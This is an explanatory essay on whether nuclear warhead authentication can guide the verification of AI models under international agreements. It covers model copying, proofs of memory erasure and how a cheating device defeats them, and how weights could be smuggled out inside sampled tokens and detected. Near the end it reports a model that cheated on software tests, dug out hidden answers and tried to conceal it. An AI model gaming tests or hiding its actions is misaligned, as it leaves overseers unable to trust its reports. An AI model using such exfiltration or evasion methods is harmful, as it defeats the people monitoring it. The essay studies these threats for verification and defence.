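# Where the Comparison Between Nuclear Warhead Authentication and the Verification of AI Models Breaks Down

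## How is a nuclear warhead authenticated, and what would be checked about an AI model?

Nuclear warhead authentication means confirming that an object presented as a nuclear warhead is one, without learning its design. Physicists and arms-control officials have worked on this problem for decades because any treaty that obliged states to dismantle warheads would raise it. A state could hand over convincing fakes and keep its real warheads in secret, so the other side would want a close inspection. But a close inspection can reveal the design, and an adversary who knew the design could fine-tune its countermeasures, as *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) explains.

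People who want verifiable agreements on artificial intelligence now cite nuclear verification as a precedent. Like a state with nuclear warheads, an AI developer holds something valuable that it will not show to a rival, and the rival may still want assurance about it. But an AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, and what matters about it is how it behaves. Its developer is usually a private company and may replace the model within months. How far the precedent applies depends on what exactly an inspector would need to know about a model, which is easier to work out by comparing it with a warhead inspection.

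### The inspection, step by step

In a warhead inspection, the host owns the warheads and the inspector acts for the other side of the agreement. No treaty has yet required such an inspection, so the sequence described here comes from research designs and from missile treaty practices that would carry over.

The host first declares how many warheads it has, of which types, and at which sites. This declaration is useful even if the host means to cheat, because detailed reporting forces a dishonest state to tell detailed lies, as Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Inspectors can expose a false figure for one base by visiting it, but they might not detect a false national total until they knew about many of the bases.

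The inspector then chooses a declared item at random and at short notice, so that the host cannot prepare a few real ones for show. The item is placed in front of a radiation detector, which can pick up the neutrons and gamma rays emitted by the plutonium and highly enriched uranium in a warhead's core from a few metres away. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the other materials in an intact warhead weaken and distort this radiation, which causes problems for both sides. The distortion may let a host pass off some other radioactive object as a warhead, and it may also give the inspector information about the warhead's internal structure.

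Because the raw reading is sensitive, the inspector never sees it. An information barrier, a layer of electronics or software between the detector and the inspector, takes in the measurement and shows only an agreed result, usually yes or no. If the result is yes, the inspector puts a tag and a tamper-indicating seal on the item's container. An unbroken seal is then the evidence that the item arriving for dismantlement is the one that passed.

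The yes or no has to answer some definite question, and designers have used two. An attribute check tests whether the item has agreed properties, such as a plutonium mass above a threshold or a certain ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. Setting the range is delicate. A narrow one gives away too much about the warhead, Mayhew and colleagues note, and a wide one makes the device easier to fool. A template check tests whether the item matches a reference item that the inspector already accepts as genuine. The two sides then have no need to agree on the physical properties that define a warhead, but everything rests on the reference. (So does physical zero-knowledge comparison, a way of matching two objects without recording anything secret about either, which *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrates.)

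*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests obtaining a trustworthy reference warhead (the template) by taking one at random from a deployed intercontinental missile during a surprise visit. A state's deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles, so one kept ready for launch is unlikely to be a dummy. This is a good argument, but it relies on the state's incentives, and no instrument confirms it. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) acknowledges that the value of every later measurement depends on the template being authentic.

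*Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* sets three standards for an authentication procedure: it should accept every real warhead, reject every hoax and reveal nothing secret. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what meeting them involves. In the experiment, the researchers sent pulses of neutrons through a target and timed their arrival on the far side. Slower neutrons have less energy and arrive later, so the arrival time gives the energy. Each uranium isotope absorbs neutrons at characteristic energies, so a dip in arrivals at the corresponding times points to that isotope.

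A complete record of arrival times would reveal a great deal about the object. The circuit that Kowitt and colleagues built keeps only the counts in two time windows, which the parties would fix in advance. The beam also passes through a uranium foil whose thickness the inspector does not know, so the inspector cannot reconstruct the object from the counts. In the experiment, plates of highly enriched uranium stood in for the reference warhead and plates of depleted uranium for a hoax. Repeated measurements of the enriched plates agreed, and the depleted plates did not match them. Metal plates are very different from an assembled warhead, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the principle than for a finished inspection tool.

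An information barrier shows the inspector only whether the warhead passed, so much of the problem becomes establishing that the measuring device can be trusted. Equipment authentication assures the inspector that the device gives correct results and that nobody has rigged it to report a pass. Equipment certification assures the host that the device is safe to use and leaks no secrets. Each side has reason to distrust a device the other supplied, so researchers have taken an interest in equipment that both can design and examine together.

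### What the treaties counted

The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly counted missiles, launchers and bombers, and dealt with warheads indirectly through agreed accounting rules. Mayhew and colleagues trace this approach to negotiators' greatest fear, a surprise attack that would disarm the victim, because a warhead in storage could play no part in such an attack. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, did cap deployed strategic warheads at 1,550, and inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried. But counting the objects on a missile does not show whether each one is a working nuclear weapon.

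The closest precedent came under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. As Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which looked just like the permitted SS-25 from the outside. Because their warhead configurations differed, inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons. This radiation measurement identified the type of missile, and the authenticity of the warheads was never in question.

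Work on warhead authentication has consisted of research and exercises. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, developed an attribute check with information barriers under the Trilateral Initiative. When political momentum faded, they had addressed only plutonium and had not resolved how to authenticate the equipment. Britain and Norway worked on dismantlement procedures from 2007 to 2015, then joined the United States and Sweden in a four-country partnership that lasted until 2019. A larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, started in 2014 and now has more than 25 member states. Mayhew and colleagues call the resulting detection systems "somewhat mature" but add that no treaty has used any of them. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication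 Protocols* reports that fear of leaks had kept the technique out of practical use for more than fifty years.

Some specialists now propose postponing the measurement. In *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024) propose giving each declared warhead a digital "passport" and putting sensors on the equipment and vehicles that handle it, so that inspectors could track it without examining it. This would be far less demanding for the host, but it would also prove less, because the system never directly tests whether the objects the host has declared to be warheads really are warheads.

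There is currently no treaty that warhead authentication could help verify. New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to *Садитесь, тройка!*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, this left Russia and the United States without any formal arms-control treaty, informal understanding or negotiation for the first time since the 1970s. In November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps towards limits on arsenals, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports. Warhead authentication is therefore a precedent for AI only as a set of techniques, which have never been tested in a real dispute between two governments over whether an object was genuine.

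### Four kinds of claim about a model

Current AI models consist mainly of weights, which are numbers that the model's owner can store as a file. Training is the long computation that sets these numbers, and the amount of computation it takes is called compute. Deploying a model means loading its weights onto chips and putting it to use.

Suppose that two rival states make an agreement under which one of them, the host, promises to retire model M and to deploy only model N, which has passed a test that both states accepted, such as a test of skill at cyberattacks. The other state, the inspector, would have to check that the host keeps both promises. A real agreement would presumably bind both states in the same way. In her foreword to Pomper and colleagues' study, the former US negotiator Rose Gottemoeller insists that arms control has to be completely reciprocal before all parties will agree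 to it.

One thing to check is identity, meaning whether the model the host deploys is the one that passed the test. If N passed in March, the inspector will want to know in June whether the host's data centres are still running N. The template check and the seal are the warhead procedures that come closest to this.

A history claim concerns how the host made the model. The agreement might cap the compute used to train N, for example. Baker gives another example, a rule that developers of large models for autonomous weapons must use certain training methods to reduce unintended behaviour. A loosely similar nuclear case is Russia's conversion of weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel for American power stations, which US monitors tracked by combining documents, measurements and continuous monitoring.

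A property claim is a claim about what a model is like, usually that it lacks a dangerous capability. Baker's example is a rule that training must stop once a model's offensive cyber abilities reach a set level on an objective benchmark. This looks like an attribute check, with a test score in place of a plutonium mass.

The last kind of claim is that something does not exist, such as a surviving copy of M on another machine or a third model that the host is secretly training. Warhead authentication doesn't help with such claims, because even a perfect device for examining declared warheads gives no information about undeclared ones. Inspectors of civil nuclear programmes did face this problem. Until the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on the facilities that states declared, but in 1991 it emerged that Iraq had run a clandestine weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The agency's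 member states responded by giving inspectors wider access to information and to undeclared places. Even so, nobody can prove an absence outright. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sets a lesser goal for AI, which is to make serious cheating detectable early enough for the other side to respond.

The agreement on M and N depends on several of these claims. N's test result is of little use unless the inspector can confirm that N is the model in use, and the promise to retire M achieves little if a copy of M is running elsewhere. If the inspector doubts that the test would have caught everything, a history claim could matter even when the test result is sound.

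No such agreement is under consideration. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. These arrangements have no verification mechanism and do not amount to arms control, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

### Who has drawn the comparison

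Baker's report is the most systematic comparison. It extends beyond warheads to the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, the treaties limiting US and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and the bans on nuclear tests. An appendix sorts the factors that bear on the analogy into similarities, differences and open questions.

| Factor | Nuclear arms control | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar** | | |
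| Dual use | Nuclear plants and uranium also produce electricity | Chips and data centres also serve permitted work |
| Sensitive information | Centrifuge, missile and bomber research; numbers and locations of weapons | Private data; AI and semiconductor research |
| Who falls under the rules | Governments and private nuclear energy companies | Governments and companies |
| Number of parties | Two-party and many-party treaties both exist | Either is possible |
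| Resistance to cheating | States may see great value in cheating | The same may come to hold |
| Accounting | Inspectors keep track of uranium | Inspectors could keep track of high-end AI chips |
| **Different** | | |
| Perceived risk | Clear demonstrations came before the treaties | Some risks are more speculative |
| Traces in the environment | Enrichment scatters distinctive particles | No obvious equivalent |
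| Checking the use of information technology | Inspectors never had to do it | Inspectors may have to judge from limited access to code, chips or models |
| Supply chain | Relatively decentralised | Highly concentrated for high-end chips |
| **Unclear** | | |
| Scale of inspection | States have found it affordable | Unknown |
| Secrets that inspectors need | Inspectors manage without much of the valuable research | Unknown |

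Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI rules. The strongest verification system in each of the three treaty families has had no known major failure, and he argues that enough preparation would reduce the foreseeable difficulties with AI to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed. That preparation is considerable, and includes privacy-protecting methods for checking chips that are not yet fully developed. His argument also covers only the training of models on large numbers of specialised chips. Of the four claims, it helps with history and with the part of absence that concerns secret training runs. It helps much less in establishing whether N is dangerous or whether a copy of M survives, which both fall under the row of the table where Baker finds no nuclear analogue.

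The former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison were more guarded in a 2023 article, from which Fujimoto and Benz summarise three differences. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but AI development is led by private companies, which may give national interests less weight. Nuclear weapons are physical and need heavy infrastructure, while AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. AI also advances so quickly that it may have changed by the time negotiators finish.

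Whether AI differs from nuclear weapons in its infrastructure depends on whether an inspector is checking a model's training or the finished model. Daley describes a cluster of thousands of advanced chips as a physical industrial installation, with power, cooling and networking that an outsider can hope to observe. This fairly describes how a leading model is trained, and it conflicts with the picture of small laboratories. The finished weights, however, are digital in exactly the sense that Kissinger and Allison meant.

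Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the US laboratory where Kowitt and colleagues ran their neutron experiment, use nuclear arms control as their main guide to military AI. They grant that no historical analogy captures AI fully, but choose this one because the stakes are comparable, it offers the longest record of hostile powers building verifiable agreements, and AI researchers already know its basic ideas. They think the analogy does not hold for verification, because nuclear inspection relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently against objective standards, while AI has no comparable way of detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. In their judgement, research that tries to explain how a model works by examining its internals has not produced evidence that experts across the field would accept. This argument concerns a model's properties and leaves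 open whether an inspector could confirm its identity.

Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". His test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a set amount of compute and to let the other side monitor it. Arms-control scholarship can help work out what an outsider can observe, what an inspector's access would reveal, and how much doubt a government will tolerate. He does not think it gives states a motive to agree. Some nuclear treaties rested partly on both sides accepting rough parity and their own vulnerability. A state that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has no comparable reason to let inspectors in, even if their equipment improves.

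## What does it mean to count or destroy a model that can be copied?

A warhead can be in only one place at a time, and counting warheads depends on this. If the host declares twelve at a base, and an inspector finds twelve there and seals their containers, none of the twelve can also be at a base the inspector has not yet visited. When the host dismantles one, it has one fewer warhead.

A dismantled warhead is hard to replace in secret. A warhead's core contains kilograms of plutonium, which a state can produce only with reactors and reprocessing plants, or of highly enriched uranium, which requires an enrichment plant. Governments' accounts of this material are never perfect, because some of it ends up in pipes and waste and every measurement has an error, but the host would have to divert several kilograms for each replacement. Dismantlement also leaves the material behind, so inspectors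 can seal it in a store and keep checking that it is there. Many warheads also contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, half of which decays in about twelve years, so maintaining a hidden stockpile takes fresh tritium and people who know how to handle it.

Some of the equipment around warheads is even easier to track. Daley cites the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos, which are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, with biotechnology fermenters, which may be producing beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A file of weights is harder to recognise than a fermenter because the drive that holds it looks like any other drive.

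### The arithmetic of copying

Mistral Large 4, a model from October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. At one byte each, they take up 1.05 terabytes and fit on one two-terabyte drive. Copying them over a network link of 10 gigabits per second takes 14 minutes. Links inside AI data centres are often much faster. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey about experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design, gives 400 gigabits per second as the speed of a regular link. At that speed, the copy takes 21 seconds.

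Copying a model uses up nothing scarce and leaves the original unchanged, and the copy does everything the original does. A computer may log the transfer, but in the agreement on models M and N, the host runs the computers and could alter the logs.

Because a model can be copied, it is difficult to say what an inspector should count. A company with many users runs many copies of a model at once and starts and stops them as demand changes. It also keeps backups and versions saved during training. An inspector who counted all of these could get a different number the next day even if the company had not cheated.

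The number of copies would not matter much anyway. A cap on warheads can tolerate a small error, because one hidden warhead beside 1,550 declared ones hardly changes the balance between two states. But a promise to retire M fails if even one file survives, because the host can load M from it onto as many chips as it owns. The surviving file doesn't have to be an exact copy. Developers routinely round weights to fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, and at half a byte per parameter the file would shrink to about 525 gigabytes. The rounded model would still behave much like M, but its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, would no longer match.

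### Proving that a device is empty

Counting copies may be hopeless, but the host could still try to show that it has destroyed the ones it declared. Suppose it says it has deleted M from a certain server. An inspector who queries the server over a cable has no obvious reason to believe the answers, because the host controls the software that produces them.

Computer scientists have a method for this situation, called a proof of secure erasure. Perito and Tsudik published the first one in 2010, according to the survey *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025). They wanted to clear malicious software from cheap devices that had no secure hardware, and they did it by filling the device so that nothing else could remain on it. If the inspector knows that a server can store two terabytes, sends it two terabytes of random data, and verifies that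 it is holding all of that data, the server has no room left for M. The data has to be random because a dishonest host could compress patterned data and keep M in the space saved.

*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes the simplest version, in which the inspector sends the random data and expects all of it back. In Perito and Tsudik's version, the device returns only a short fingerprint of the data. It computes the fingerprint with a key made up of the last bits to arrive, so it cannot start the calculation before it has received everything.

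A cheating device can defeat both versions with the help of a second machine. It passes the random data to that machine, keeps M in its own memory, and forwards the second machine's answers. The early designs therefore required the inspector to isolate the device, for example with a Faraday cage or a jammer. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces isolation with timing. After the device has filled its memory, the inspector asks for the contents of randomly chosen blocks, one at a time, and measures how long each answer takes. Answers relayed from a distant machine arrive too late.

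Sending enough random data to fill the memory is slow, so Bursuc and colleagues also designed versions in which the inspector sends only a short starting value. The device uses it to compute and store a long series of hashes, each of which depends on earlier ones. If the device discards some hashes to make room for other data, it has to recompute them when the inspector asks for them, and the series is structured so that this takes longer than the time limit.

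The guarantee is statistical and covers only most of the memory. Gil-Pons and colleagues give the example of a device with 8 kilobytes of memory that answers 71 timed questions. If the inspector accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fooled, the proof covers 90% of the memory. Their experiments used three microcontrollers with between 138 and 440 kilobytes each, and M would need millions of times more memory.

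Amodo Design has tried the method on AI hardware. Its engineers calculated that a cheat could compute about 40,900 hashes in one millisecond on the server's main processor, so they built the series to require at least 65,536 hashes to recover a discarded value. samdorey estimates from tests on Nvidia's H200 chips that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Wiping the tray's drives as well could take more than 24 hours. The tested drive was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 once its fast cache was full.

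All connected devices also have to be full at the same moment, because a host could otherwise move M from one to the next before the wipe. Inspectors cannot yet rely on response times to detect data fetched from another server. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published for comment, puts a read from a server's own memory at roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds and a fetch from another server at one to two microseconds. A probe close to the server should be able to detect the difference, but the draft's author knows of no demonstration on AI hardware. Until there is one, the inspector would have to wipe a whole cluster together or physically disconnect its parts.

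Wiping always leaves a little memory unerased, because the wiping program itself has to occupy some. Amodo Design hopes to keep this below about one gigabyte. That is a good result for a single server, since it is a thousandth of M, but if every tray in a cluster kept a gigabyte, about a thousand trays could together hold a complete copy of M. The inspector also has to know each device's true capacity, but flash drives contain spare storage that ordinary software cannot reach. Bursuc and colleagues and Gil-Pons and colleagues both note that their proofs do not rule out recovery of erased data by advanced forensic techniques. A host could go further and shred its drives.

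These are engineering problems, and some look solvable, but solving all of them would not establish that M is gone. A proof of secure erasure shows that one device, during one session, had no room for anything except the inspector's data. The host could already have copied M to a drive elsewhere. The proof also does not show that M was ever on the device, so a host could offer servers that never ran it. Dismantling a sealed warhead that has passed authentication is better evidence on both points, because the inspector has grounds to think the warhead was genuine and the host cannot still have it.

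### Hidden warheads are a problem too

Warhead authentication cannot detect undeclared warheads, just as AI verification cannot detect undeclared copies of a model. A state could have set some warheads aside before it made its first declaration.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second task involves both accounting for all the work done in known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. Technical proposals tend not to cover hidden data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a scheme for recording what goes in and out of known clusters, places undeclared computing resources "fully outside of the scope". When a reader of the *System overview* draft objected that a government could build data centres without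 its rival's knowledge, the draft's author agreed that the problem was very important but said its solutions looked more political than technical.

Warheads and models differ in how a surplus item comes into being. A hidden warhead either dates from before the agreement or comes from a production line that has to obtain plutonium or uranium, so inspectors who watch the production sites for long enough can narrow down how many there might be. A surplus copy of M can be made in minutes, at any time until the host erases the last declared copy, so the period inspectors must account for grows each day M stays in service. An engineer or an intruder with access to the files could make a copy without orders from the host's government.

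If the last copy of M were gone, the host would have to train M again. That takes a large cluster and resembles producing plutonium much more than copying a file does. Retiring M could therefore matter a good deal if M had never left a known set of machines.

Inspecting either a warhead or a model could also leak secrets, and a spy can copy a warhead's design as easily as a file. But a state that steals the design still needs fissile material, factories and engineers to build a weapon, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. If an inspection of M let a copy escape, it would undo the retirement, because M would still exist even after the host had honestly erased every file it had.

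### Could the host keep M from spreading?

One reply is that a stored copy is less dangerous than a stored warhead because it does nothing until somebody loads the weights onto suitable chips, which are physical objects that an inspector can count. This is the strongest reason to try to control chips instead of files. But a model can run on very few chips. Eight H200s, which fit in one server, have 141 gigabytes of memory each, just enough together to hold a model of 1.05 terabytes. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Monitoring on that scale could prevent the host from offering M to millions of people or using it throughout its armed forces, but it would miss a single server. How much that matters depends on why the two states wanted M retired. If they feared its skill at cyberattacks, a small team with one server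 might be a serious concern.

Another possibility is to prevent M from leaving the machines on which the host has declared it. Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large. A spy can't memorise a terabyte as they could a password, so they would have to send it out through a cable or carry it out on a drive.

A model is useful only if it can send replies, so a company can't block that route out of its server. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how an intruder who controls the server could smuggle weights out inside ordinary answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each one, it calculates the probability of every possible token, and the server uses a random number to pick one according to those probabilities. The intruder can replace the random pick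 with a choice that encodes a few bits of the weights. The answer still reads normally, and an accomplice posing as a customer decodes it.

Rinberg and colleagues' defence relies on the seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers. The company logs the prompt, the reply and the seed. A separate trusted server then re-executes a random sample of the logged requests. With the same seed it should pick the same tokens, and it nearly always does. In their experiments only about 2% of tokens were in doubt, because chips round their sums slightly differently from one run to the next, and the smuggler has to hide information within that variation. A position in the reply where the check would accept only one token can carry no hidden information, and a position where it would accept two can carry at most one bit. Adding up these limits gives the maximum possible leakage,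 whatever encoding the smuggler uses.

For a model with 30 billion parameters, the upper limit on leaked information was less than 0.5% of what could otherwise have leaked, which would slow a thief down by a factor of more than 200. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of one, and by then the company might have replaced the model. The false alarm rate is less clear, because the paper gives it as below 1% in its abstract and as 0.01% in its main text.

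*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), a follow-up that includes one of the original team, was less encouraging about the 2025 detector, though not about the principle. When set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, the detector went off on nearly all the normal traffic and missed the simpler kind of leak completely. That alarm rule was partly the follow-up team's own choice, because Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many replies. The follow-up's new method adds up weak signs across replies. On four models it caught the simpler leaks after a median of 6 to 14 replies, with no false alarms. Even after 250 replies, it missed some slower leaks by an attacker who knew the seed. Those leaks carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token, and leaking M at that rate would take hundreds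 of trillions of tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking replies can limit this channel but cannot close it, and that small secrets could still escape.

These results are more useful to a company that fears thieves than to two states verifying an agreement, because there the suspect is the host. Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody steals the hardware, that no signals escape by other routes, and that the trusted server is honest. A host that wanted to keep M could break all three assumptions, most simply by having an employee walk out with a drive. The inspector would need its own equipment on the cables and guards at the doors. The *System overview* draft proposes such an arrangement and argues that shielding and jamming could limit hidden radio or power-line signals to kilobits per second, though not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending M out would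 take more than 260 years. So the electronic routes may be manageable, and the security of the arrangement could depend mainly on searching people's bags.

None of this helps if the developer has already published the weights. Once anyone can download a model, nobody has a list of who did, and the developer cannot recall the copies. It can withdraw the licence and delete its own files, but an inspector could no longer confirm a promise that the model has been retired. A host could at most offer to stop running the model in its own data centres.

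Secret copies of a closed model lead to nearly the same position if the checks begin too late. Daley observes that if monitoring detects a forbidden training run only after the host has trained and copied the model, it provides "information, not a warning", because the other state can no longer prevent the problem. He therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps. For a model they have yet to train, the two states could agree to keep the weights on monitored machines from the first day, and a later proof of erasure on those machines would then be useful. The host trained M with no inspector watching, so inspectors can check a promise to retire it only as a promise not to run it on any large number of known chips.

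## Can a measurement settle what a model is able to do?

The agreement on M and N also relies on a test. The host is allowed to deploy N because N showed too little skill at cyberattacks to alarm either state, so the inspector needs to know that the result reflects what N can do. The corresponding step in a warhead inspection is a radiation measurement, which is unusually good evidence.

### What a radiation detector settles

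Every isotope of uranium and plutonium is radioactive and decays at its own fixed rate. Many of these decays release gamma rays at fixed energies, so a precise detector can tell which isotope a gamma ray came from. Some isotopes also split spontaneously and release neutrons. In *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990) calculated that a kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium emits about 56,000 neutrons per second, nearly all from plutonium-240, which makes up only 6% of the metal.

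One hypothetical warhead contains 4 kilograms of plutonium and emits 400,000 neutrons per second. At 25 metres, those neutrons are spread over a sphere of about 7,850 square metres, so roughly 51 pass through each square metre every second. The natural background is about 50, so the warhead doubles the count.

The host cannot change how fast plutonium decays by altering its surroundings, and the plutonium cannot respond to being inspected. A reading taken one day is therefore good evidence about the same object the next.

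### Telling an SS-25 from an SS-20

American inspectors relied on these properties to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Fujimoto and Benz call the two missiles "externally identical", but the treaty's wording is narrower. Article VI of the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lets each side build a permitted missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned one. The Moscow Times (2012) describes the SS-25 as slightly larger, and DeVolpi (1989) reported in *Arms Control Treaty Verification* that the missiles' diameters differed enough to show up in a gamma-ray image.

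SS-25s were hard to verify in the field because they sat inside sealed canisters on their launchers, and the United States worried that such a canister might conceal an SS-20. The treaty let inspectors make images of canisters at the gate of the missile factory, but on short-notice visits to bases they could only look at an SS-25 canister from outside, measure its dimensions and use radiation detectors.

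The Soviet SS-25 missile carried one warhead and the SS-20 carried three. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union based an inspection procedure on this difference. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base of each type and measured the fast neutrons coming from the missile canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark for later inspections. A missile at a converted base passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random to be opened, whatever the readings were.

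Three similar warheads emit about three times as many neutrons as one, so a tolerance of 50% left plenty of room for error. The inspectors also learned very little about the warheads. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, this was the treaty's only verification measure that dealt with the weapons' nuclear components.

Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors later used the equipment under START and New START, the treaties on long-range weapons, to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. A measurement can therefore support a claim that a warhead is absent as well as a claim that one is present, provided that nothing is hiding the radiation.

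### Shields and fakes

A host can try to block the radiation. Fetter and colleagues estimated that hiding the plutonium warhead described above from a hand-held detector one metre away would require a blanket of lithium hydride 20 centimetres thick and weighing at least 300 kilograms. Such a blanket is impractical on most deployed weapons, but a host could put warheads in shielded boxes or rooms during an inspection. Uranium is harder to detect even without shielding. A hypothetical warhead with a uranium core surrounded by a tungsten layer emits only about 30 neutrons per second, which a portable detector could barely detect even at close range. Fetter and colleagues doubted that either country had such a warhead but thought one could be designed.

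An inspector who suspects shielding can ask for further measurements. Hiding plutonium takes heavy material that is itself detectable, so high-energy X-rays reveal either a warhead's dense core or the shielding that conceals it. A beam of neutrons can also reveal a hidden core by inducing fission. Both methods cost more than passive detection and may expose secrets.

The opposite trick is to offer a fake. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* distinguishes isotopic hoaxes, which replace a valuable ingredient with a cheaper one such as reactor-grade plutonium, from geometric hoaxes, which contain the right isotopes in a shape that would not work as a weapon. *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures* (Fichtlscherer and Kütt, 2024) simulated attempts to fool three proposed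 inspection systems with fakes, including mixtures of gamma-emitting isotopes. It found that many warhead signatures are not unique and may be possible to imitate. Systems that sorted the gamma rays into only a few energy bands also had trouble with genuine warheads of different ages.

A higher-resolution detector makes faking harder, but *Can We Fake Gamma Emissions Of Nuclear Warheads?* points out that a lower-resolution one better protects the warhead's design. So even a radiation measurement leaves some doubt, and how much depends partly on what the parties negotiate. That doubt is at least manageable, because a host that wants to cheat has to obtain particular materials, and physicists can work out in advance which combinations would pass.

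### One model, several scores

A model's weights are in one respect easier to measure than plutonium, because an inspector with access to the file could read every number exactly, with no background noise or shielding. But nobody can work out from those numbers what the model is able to do. Warhead inspectors don't have to test whether a warhead would explode, because they can rely on physics to predict what a certain mass of plutonium in a certain arrangement will do. No comparable theory exists for a trillion weights, so an inspector has to run the model to find out.

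A model's performance in a test depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its abilities through prompts, tools, further training and computing budget. A test can show that a model has a capability, such as breaking into a network, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the testers may have given it poor tools or stopped too early.

A result from September 2026 illustrates how much elicitation can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it must discover the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, published on the same day. They differ because ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions. The standard harness let Astra carry forward notes it had chosen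 to keep. The other preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work.

The higher score also cost less to obtain, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 percentage points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard harness.

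If two states had agreed to ban any model scoring above 80%, Astra's legality would have depended on the harness used to test it. An inspector who wants to know what Astra can do should take the higher of the two scores, but that score exists only because someone built the better harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had puzzled the company. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels with the two settings enabled.

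OpenAI had good commercial reasons to look for those settings. Under the agreement on M and N, the host would have the opposite incentive, because it would benefit from a harness in which N did badly. The host also knows N better than anyone else does.

Sol also caused trouble for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated on some of the tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that it took advantage of software flaws in the tests, dug out answers that were meant to stay hidden, and attempted to conceal what it had done. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

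| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the problem to a scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

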